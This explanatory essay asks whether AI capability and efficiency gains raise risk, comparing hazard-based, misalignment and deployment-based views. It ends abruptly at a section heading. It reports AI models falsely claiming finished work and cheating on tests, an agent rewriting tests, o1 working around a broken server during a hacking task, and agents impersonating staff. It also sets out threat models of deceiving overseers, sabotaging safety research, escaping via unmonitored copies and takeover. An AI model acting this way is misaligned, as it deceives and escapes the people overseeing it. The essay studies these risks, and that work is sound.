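# Do Capability and Efficiency Gains in AI Increase Risk?

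## What capability, efficiency, hazard and risk mean

The risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that an AI system contributes to some harm, combined with how severe that harm would be. Companies release new AI models every few weeks, and most releases bring higher test scores, lower prices or both. Researchers, companies and governments disagree on whether these gains make the world more dangerous. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also comes from confusing the claim that a model got better with the claim that the world got more dangerous.

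The first claim concerns the model alone, and a tester with access to it can often settle it in days. The second also depends on who uses the model, which tools and permissions they give it, what the developer blocks, and how well possible victims can defend themselves. Those facts take longer to collect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts from more than 30 countries, describes the result as an "evidence dilemma" in which systems improve quickly but evidence on their risks arrives slowly, so governments can err either by acting early or by waiting.

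Two AI products with the same underlying capabilities can carry different risks. In November 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone with a paid subscription can use it. Mythos is available to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical work. The risk of each product depends partly on who can use it and under what restrictions, so testing the underlying model would not show how large either risk is.

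### Four kinds of gain

"Better" can mean at least four things. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the first two, performance and capability. Performance is a directly measured score, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Capability is what the model can do in practice, such as solving a coding problem, and is harder to measure. Benchmarks, the field's standard tests, can reflect either. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, measures performance because it tests image classifiers on the task developers trained them to do. An exam in law or science is better evidence of capability, because developers did not train the model merely to pass that exam.

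Performance can rise without adding useful capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and a further fraction of a percent changes little. Capability can rise after initial training ends. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to later refinement and to "inference-time scaling", which means letting a model use more computation on intermediate steps before it answers.

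The third kind of gain is cheaper training. Pilz and colleagues use the term *compute efficiency* for the performance that a given sum spent on training compute (the computation that goes into making a model) will buy. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the price performance of hardware, *f_h*, converts the dollars into a number of operations, and the efficiency of the algorithms, *f_a*, converts the operations into performance *p*:

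*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Both functions improve with time. Machine learning chips have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold over four years. This is close to the actual fall in the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. For recent general-purpose models, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software alone reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. As a result, more developers can afford a given level of performance, and each developer gets more performance for the same money.

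Fourth, a finished model can become cheaper or faster to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (the unit of text companies charge for) fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 for equal performance, with large differences between tasks. But Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Hardware supply also matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity of chips to run AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year.

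One release often combines several of these. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to company figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on a test of long professional assignments while producing 22% fewer output tokens. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%, so the bill for output on that test would fall by about 38% in total. Critics who worry about new abilities could point to the higher score, while those who worry about cheap mass use could point to the lower bill.

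### From smooth gains to abrupt ones

Pilz and colleagues observe that performance rises continuously while capabilities may emerge abruptly. Long tasks are one reason this can happen. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about once in 38,000 tries. At 99% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%.

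In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure reliability in "nines". A success probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. On that scale, the imaginary model improved by the same amount twice. Someone who watched only finished jobs would have seen no progress while the model rose to one nine, and then would have seen it suddenly start to work.

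Real agents can do better than this arithmetic suggests because they can notice and repair mistakes, although Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still recover badly from basic errors in long workflows. Some jumps also come from how benchmarks are scored. One legal benchmark on which OpenAI reported results gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, so a model could improve a good deal before its score changed. But many harmful projects are also all-or-nothing. A break-in that fails at the last step yields no stolen data, so a steady trend in performance is weak grounds for expecting a steady trend in danger.

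The broadest measure of recent gains is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines at least four benchmark scores per model from a pool of over three dozen tests, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary. Globaia, a site that charts the index, notes that it is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, at 150. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change slightly earlier, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The other common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit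 that tests AI agents, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or, for a stricter figure, 80% of the time). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Results below 16 hours also depend on the method. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later correction that reduced recent models' figures by up to 20%. High scores on these measures do not guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2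 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores, and reported that none met its standard for an employee.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow their vocabulary from industries that have managed dangerous systems for decades. A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them once they do. They write the relation as

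*Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability*

and add that the multiplication signs merely indicate interaction. Their example is a leak at a chemical plant. The owner can switch to less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Any of the three lowers the risk, and the last two do so with exactly the same chemicals in the tanks.

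In these terms, a model that can find flaws in software is a hazard. On an isolated computer, it endangers very little. Connecting it to the internet and giving it passwords increases exposure, even though its capabilities have not changed. Researchers call such tools, permissions and access the model's *affordances*. A company that repairs its software promptly is less vulnerable. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort safety research similarly. Work on robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims people intend, reduces the hazard itself.

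A small incident at Epoch AI in October 2026 illustrates the difference. During another organisation's evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The hazard was real and the site was exposed to it, but Epoch AI says the agents reached no private data. The episode should therefore not be counted as a data theft, though it still provides information about future attempts.

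The equation works best when people can adjust its terms separately. They can do this at a chemical plant, where the chemicals have no effect on the fence around them. A very capable AI agent, however, might find a way past its own restrictions, so a larger hazard would also increase exposure. Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a longer version of the equation, which divides by the ability to cope with an accident. They warn that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a strong AI system, which would make the calculated risk unlimited.

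### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Harm can come from misuse, accidents or misalignment. In misuse, a person sets out to do damage and uses the model to help. In an accident, the model fails at a task that everyone involved wanted done properly, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder. In misalignment, the model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want, and it may do so with great competence. For example, an agent may understand that a program should pass its tests, but rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

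Bengio and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, which is the gravest form misalignment could take. Systemic risks include labour market disruption and the erosion of human autonomy. These effects can arise even when every model does what its user asked, and they fit poorly into any account of risk based on separate incidents.

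A gain in capability can affect the three routes to harm differently. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note in *Safetywashing*, a study of what safety benchmarks measure, that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. For misalignment, the direction depends on *propensity*, which is how often a model behaves in a given way, rather than whether it can. Greater capability makes an unwanted plan more likely to work, but finding out whether more capable models form such plans more or less often requires observing them.

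### Expected harm, with an example

For comparing one year or one model with another, it helps to have a formula whose multiplication signs can be taken literally:

*Expected harm = Σ (attempts × chance of success × harm per success)*

The sum runs over all threats. For misuse, an attempt is someone trying to do damage. For accidents and misalignment, "attempt" is used loosely to mean an occasion when the model could go wrong, and "success" to mean that it does and causes damage. Each kind of gain tends to affect a different term. New capabilities raise the chance that a malicious attempt succeeds and may increase the harm it does. When models cost less to run, people can make more attempts for the same money. When models cost less to train, more people can build their own, some without safeguards. Defenders reduce risk by lowering the chance of success and the harm per success.

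The figures in this example are invented. Each year, people make 1,000 attempts at fraud using a model that has no safeguards. 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs its victims $1 million. A new model then triples the chance of success, and its developer adds safeguards that stop 80% of attempts.

| Invented case | Attempts that get through | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year | Relative to the old model |
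|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million | 1 |
| New model with safeguards | 200 | 3% | $1 million | $6 million | 0.6 |
| New model without safeguards | 1,000 | 3% | $1 million | $30 million | 3 |

The more capable model has the same capability in the second and third rows, but it carries less risk than the old model in the second and three times as much in the third. If a gain multiplies the chance of success by *g*, new safeguards must stop more than 1 − 1/*g* of the attempts for risk to fall. That means more than two thirds of attempts for a threefold gain and more than 90% for a tenfold gain.

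The change in risk depends on what safeguards the old model had. If they already stopped 80% of attempts, the same safeguards on the new model would leave the risk three times as high as before, and the developer would have to stop about 93% of attempts to keep the risk unchanged. If the better model attracted two thirds more fraudsters, the extra attempts would cancel the whole reduction in the second row. The table also assumes that people stopped by the safeguards give up, but some would rephrase the request or switch to another model. And it counts all the harm from these attempts, while a policymaker might care only about marginal risk, the part that people could not have caused without the model.

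Adding a second threat can change the result again. Suppose accidents with the old model cost $10 million a year, and the new model halves that because it is more reliable. Total expected harm from both threats was $20 million a year with the old model. With the new model, it falls to $11 million if the safeguards are in place and rises to $35 million if they are not. A study of accidents alone would show an improvement in both cases.

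An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A certain loss of $10 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but an insurer or a government would treat them very differently. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that for most systems, the remaining risk becomes acceptable above some level of reliability. But they argue that an existential catastrophe, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, cannot be allowed to happen even once, so each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) is about as valuable as the one before.

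## The view that more capable AI is more dangerous by default

People who hold this view expect harm to rise if a developer improves a model and changes nothing else, because greater capability raises several terms of the expected-harm sum at once. The words "by default" allow for safeguards like those in the invented fraud example. But they would add that the extra danger in that example came automatically with the new model, while somebody had to build and maintain the safeguards.

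### How misalignment risk grows

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the technical AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three mechanisms in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025). The first is that "egregious" misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them, becomes more likely and harder to detect. Many current models work through hard problems in written steps, which people or other programs can read. A model that can reason more without writing anything down could plan a deception that its developers neither notice nor train away. Greenblatt expects this opaque reasoning to improve as models do, although he is unsure how it will relate to written reasoning. He also expects more of future models' ability to come from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) on long tasks,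 which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

Supervision also becomes harder because people struggle to grade a stronger model's work. As a reader points out in the comments on the essay, people can oversee a weak model fairly well, both in training and in use. If graders make systematic mistakes with a stronger model, training rewards it for exploiting them. Greenblatt describes a mild version of this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). When he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified projects, it often skipped the difficult parts and reported that it had finished. Opus 4.6 did so less severely. On very hard tasks, models commonly cheated without making this clear. AI reviewers sometimes believed the misleading reports, occasionally even when he had told them exactly which kind of cheating to look for.

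This is mostly one researcher's experience on tasks near the limit of what the models could do. He does not think the models were sabotaging him on purpose, and he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, such as those where experts often disagree. Better models are the ones people will trust with such work.

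Exposure to the hazard also grows with capability, because people use better models more and give them more freedom to act. When Greenblatt wrote in 2025, companies mostly kept AI out of high-stakes settings and had people check its output, largely because the models were not good enough to use any other way. Once a model can run a whole project, checking every step loses much of the benefit. He therefore expects companies to run powerful models autonomously, at massive scale and with broad permissions.

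Greenblatt distinguishes affordances that people grant on purpose from power that a model takes against their wishes. One reader objected that this distinction is unclear in any organisation, because a clever middle manager who always cooperates can still gain more and more authority under a passive chief executive. If so, a developer who watches only for disobedience could miss some of the power a model gains.

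Finally, a more capable model can achieve more if it acts against its developers. It could quietly weaken computer security or sabotage safety research while still doing its assigned job. It would also have a better chance of escaping its developer's control, for example by running copies of itself that nobody monitors. To take over the world after escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which Greenblatt considers hard even for an AI whose developer had been completely reckless.

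Because a catastrophe of this kind needs all three conditions, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 10% chance of an opportunity to do catastrophic damage if it is, and a 5% chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall chance is 0.025%. If a new model triples each figure, the overall chance becomes 0.675%, which is 27 times as high. This helps explain why Greenblatt expects risk to rise rapidly around the point where AI can replace large fractions of human intellectual work. He also expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the total risk is large, at least if models stop reasoning in text that people can read. This could happen if the other two probabilities were still low.

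He defines three levels of capability by how much AI speeds up AI research. For each level, he gives the chance of an AI takeover that he considers about as bad as the risk in question.

| Effect of AI on AI research | Greenblatt's guess at unmitigated risk |
|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | 0.25% |
| Tenfold speed-up | 5% |
| Full automation | 25% |

These figures are Greenblatt's judgements rather than experimental results, and he describes them as very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. "Unmitigated" means that the company makes no particular effort against non-obvious misalignment, so the figures indicate how much safeguarding he thinks would be needed and are not forecasts.

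His guesses are more useful for seeing how he thinks risk grows with speed-up than for estimating how large the risk is. Between the first two rows, the speed-up grows 3.3-fold while the guessed risk grows 20-fold. The step to full automation multiplies the risk by only five, but that adds 20 percentage points, compared with less than five for the previous step. If he is right about this pattern, gains near the automation of research are far more worrying than similar-looking gains well below it.

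### Skills that serve attackers and defenders alike

A similar argument applies to misuse, even if the model is not misaligned. When a developer improves a general skill such as coding, the model becomes more useful to attackers as well as defenders. To fix a security flaw, a model has to read the code, find the mistake and work out how an attacker could exploit it. An attack requires the same steps. The developer can train the model to refuse attackers' requests, or restrict who can use it, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But anyone who gets past these safeguards can still use the skill.

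On this argument, better coding or chemistry always increases the hazard. Total harm need not rise, however, because defenders have the better model too. Suppose attackers find a given flaw with probability *x*, and defenders independently find and repair it first with the same probability. The chance of a break-in is then

*x(1 − x)*

The chance of a break-in is 16% when *x* is 20%, 25% when *x* is 50%, and 16% again when *x* is 80%. As both sides steadily improve, break-ins become more common at first and then rarer.

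Real contests between attackers and defenders are seldom even. Computer owners may take months to install an available patch, and people exposed to a new pathogen have no defense as quick as a software update. A gain in a general AI skill increases what attackers could do, but its effect on risk depends on how fast defenders use the same skill, which varies by threat.

### The claim that gains past some level are catastrophic

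Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a much stronger position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. A reviewer explains in *Book Review* that they mean everyone would die if anyone built it under anything like present conditions and techniques. The reviewer agrees, but would add "probably". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% in *The Problem*, unless governments respond aggressively.

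That figure is also a judgement. It does not directly contradict Greenblatt's 25%, because he was considering AI just capable enough to automate AI research, while MIRI is considering the AI that such research would lead to.

The argument's first claim is that AI will not stop at human level. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any human. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can often add computing power by connecting more chips.

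MIRI then argues that the ability to finish long tasks comes with persistence. Unexpected obstacles keep disrupting plans, so a system that completes a long project must keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it, but it never stops playing to win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts the book's example of o1, an OpenAI model tasked with retrieving files by breaking into computer systems. One of the servers was off because of a programmer's mistake, but o1 found an open port, started the server and completed the task. A person trying to switch off such a system or change its goal is another obstacle for it to overcome, and money and influence are useful for almost any goal.

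All this would be harmless if the AI had the right goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly would not, because developers do not write goals into a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and many different internal drives could produce those outputs. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who found energy-rich food and so left humans with a taste for sweetness. Sweet foods supplied energy until people could make sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains none. An AI trained to win people's approval might similarly pursue something quite different once it had the power to do so. It would not need to hate people to harm them. AI Frontiers gives the example of people destroying the habitat of orangutans because they want the land, though few of them bear orangutans any ill will.

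Developers normally correct such faults by testing, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that testing fails in the one case that matters. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that developers must align an AI before it is able to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold once it can. They imagine giving a colleague, Bob, mock powers over a town to test whether he would make a safe dictator. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is a different system from one that can recognise a real chance.

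Critics dispute several of these steps. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in an essay quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The book's argument does depend heavily on analogies. Evolution is an example of an optimising process producing drives that later diverged from what it selected for, but AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect, retrain and withdraw a model.

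In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an AI safety researcher raises the objection most relevant to small gains. He argues that there is no sharp "before" and "after", since capabilities have grown continuously and different skills pass the human level at different times, and that defenders get stronger AI as well. If models were developing hostile aims, he expects people would see increasingly large failures long before any model could take over. For such failures not to appear, models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

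One commenter replied that smooth progress does not remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and a failure that kills the observers. Another made the disagreement more precise by supposing that AIs above capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only models below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. If X were higher than Y, they would be much more likely to get a warning in time. Incidents such as the October 2026 probing of Epoch AI's website fit the researcher's prediction that early failures will be visible, but they do not settle the disagreement, because the second commenter would also expect visible failures from models below X.

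### Small gains and hidden thresholds

Risk can rise with every gain and still be negligible for most of them. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe depends on a capability level *c* as follows:

*R(c) = 1 / (1 + 10^(8 − c))*

The formula is invented, and its only purpose is to give a curve that is flat at first and then steep.

| Capability level | Chance of catastrophe | Increase over previous level, in percentage points | Steps left to level 7 |
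|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001% | – | 4 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.009 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 2 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 7 | 9% | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 41 | – |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 adds less than one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe. A tester who examined only the level 4 model could correctly call it safe by most standards. But that model is also a quarter of the way from level 3 to level 7, where the chance of catastrophe is about one in eleven. A release can therefore bring a dangerous model nearer even when the released model is safe. Showing that it does so takes separate evidence, because a release brings level 7 nearer only if later developers build on it or if it attracts money and talent that speed them up. A product that merely repackages known methods might do neither.

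A government that knew this curve could permit everything up to level 6 and stop there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows the curve. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they point to nuclear fission, where adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. In an idealised reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons and runs for 1,000 generations, 0.99 new neutrons per neutron leaves essentially none, while 1.01 leaves about 21 million.

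Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. It grew gradually and has no separate module for engineering, yet only humans have reached the moon. This is good evidence that gradual growth can have abrupt results, but it says little about where a threshold for AI might lie, since it concerns one lineage and nobody knows which change mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this. They suggest that language may have been decisive for humans, but note that it might not work as a threshold for AI systems, which had some knowledge of language from the start.

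MIRI also argues that its conclusion does not require a threshold, because slow improvement would eventually produce superintelligence too. In its view, thresholds matter because they shorten the time available to respond. A commenter on *The Problem* thinks MIRI's case does in effect depend on very fast progress, because several years of work with nearly human-level systems would give researchers something closer to the real problem to study.

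If a threshold exists and nobody knows where it is, each step carries a risk even though almost every step is harmless. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Suppose the top is equally likely to be any of the next 20 rungs. The next step then carries a 5% risk. After ten safe steps, the top must be among the remaining ten, so the next step carries a 10% risk. On these assumptions, the risk of the next step rises with each safe one.

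Other assumptions reverse the result. Someone who thinks that every rung carries the same unknown risk might use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a run of outcomes. If there have been *n* safe steps and no disasters, it gives the next step a risk of

*1 / (n + 2)*

That is about 8% after ten safe steps and 1% after 98, so in this case a good record is reassuring. The non-review argues that experience with AI so far does not support the ladder picture, but that experience would be the same if the picture were right and we had not yet reached the top rung. Evidence about partial failures is more useful than a count of safe releases. If the harm from misaligned models grows visibly as they become more capable, developers get some warning of the steep part of the curve. If misbehaviour becomes rarer, they still have to find out whether the models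 behave better or have learned to hide it.

### Whether the view condemns every improvement

Critics can object that if any gain might be the fatal one, the argument rules out every improvement, including better translation and more accurate reading of medical scans. It would then be of little help to someone deciding what to release.

Part of the reply is that danger depends more on how general a system's abilities are than on how strong they are. The essay *Stop AI now* accepts that a system trained only to play chess or Go is probably safe, since people can make a fairly strong case that it lacks dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in *Can a technology really be stopped?*. They would ban research towards more capable general AI, but the ban would not need to remove existing chatbots or self-driving cars, and they favour exceptions for medical AI that has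 adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They accept that people would lose whatever improvements lie between today's models and the first lethal one.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends a ban on research as well as controls on chips, because further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. The ban would also cover some gains in efficiency. A more efficient training method does not make existing models more capable, but it lets more developers build more capable ones.

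Others would set a limit in advance and permit every gain below it. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. Its author would prefer to stop now but expects a future limit to be more politically acceptable. Two months of full-time work is over 300 hours, far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure reliably, so the proposal would first require much longer tests.

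It is also unclear where such a line belongs. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that the appropriate thresholds remain uncertain, even though governments are discussing them as a policy tool. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) sketch of the approach, key actors make educated guesses about which capabilities should trigger stronger protections ("tripwires") and revise those guesses as they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of gradual adjustment in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, arguing that AI could automate its own research inside a company with no public warning.

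The objection therefore has more force against Yudkowsky and Soares than against Greenblatt. Greenblatt can consistently accept a modest improvement to a weak model, because his guesses of the risk are low until AI greatly speeds up research. Yudkowsky and Soares would give up many harmless general gains, because they do not believe anyone can tell which gain will be the last harmless one.

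## The view that deployment, not capability, determines risk

People who hold this view expect AI models to keep getting more capable, but think the harm depends mainly on what people and organisations do with them. On this view, a gain in the laboratory harms nobody until someone builds it into a product, deploys it and gives it power over something important. People can intervene at each of these steps. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want to stop development itself.

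Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the best-known version of this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They exclude military AI from their analysis and describe the essay as a statement of a worldview rather than a defence of a single proposition.

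### From a new method to widespread use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products and applications. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the slower spread of its use across the economy. Methods can improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades because organisations have to change how they work.

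People who hold this view cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Products also take longer to develop where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, where they collect better data. That loop has taken over two decades, because safety limits how far developers can expand the driving in each round. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so each one may have to learn separately how to use AI well.

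AI appears, by some measures, to be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. Their objections weaken the case that adoption is unusually fast, but don't show that it is slow. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) gives a more recent example of deployment lagging behind capability. OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open questions, while the columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a funds transfer.

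Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this account of diffusion that both benefits and risks arise primarily from deployment rather than development, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts".

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Yudkowsky and Soares use the growth of the human brain to show how a gradual change can have abrupt results. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They attribute this increase in power to knowledge and tools.

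Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to catastrophe in two steps. First, rising capability gives AI systems more power. Then those systems escape human control. In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they focus on making powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely, but they would focus on the first step and prevent capable systems from gaining so much power.

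Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from computer security and safety engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that would either destroy the benefit of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

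Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Greenblatt, who expects companies to give better models broad permissions. They expect market forces to discourage this, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

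But their essay also includes a case where the market failed. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and it is hard to prove which harms those algorithms caused. A car crash quickly damages the manufacturer's reputation, but an AI agent that subtly sabotaged research, as Greenblatt fears, might leave no comparable evidence, so customers would have little reason to avoid its developer.

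Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to earn power gradually by passing tests in less important settings. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything consequential. This is a good reply to the fear of an AI that takes instructions too literally, but it is weaker against an AI that behaves well during tests in order to gain power, the case Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with Bob. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help people detect it.

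They classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Calling the risk speculative therefore does not imply that it is small, and is more a reason to study it than to ignore it.

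*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues that people like the framework mainly because they want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may bring tremendous changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on their belief that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI. So that others can judge this belief, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Evidence that AI raises more charitable donations than people do would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

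### Why a model cannot be made safe in isolation

The case against relying on safer models is clearest for misuse. An attacker might try to break into a large company with phishing emails, which trick employees into handing over their passwords. The attacker could use AI to scan social media, pick out employees who have posted personal information, and write each of them a convincing message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the purpose is visible only in the attacker's own code, which combines them. A request to the model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender works in marketing or fraud.

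Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model strict enough to stop an attacker would refuse much legitimate work, while a more permissive one would help the attacker. They had already made this argument in March 2024 in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's personal data, but this would violate the principle of least privilege and expose that data to theft.

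They would therefore put the main defences "downstream" of the model, where the attack arrives. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, and companies can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

The argument is less persuasive for requests that reveal their purpose, such as one for complete instructions to make a pathogen. Safeguards can also be useful without being reliable, as in the invented fraud example. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual attackers. A developer can also collect some of the missing context before a model receives any request. When Anthropic requires organisations to apply for Mythos, it learns something about who they are that a prompt would not show.

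### Resilience instead of limits on development

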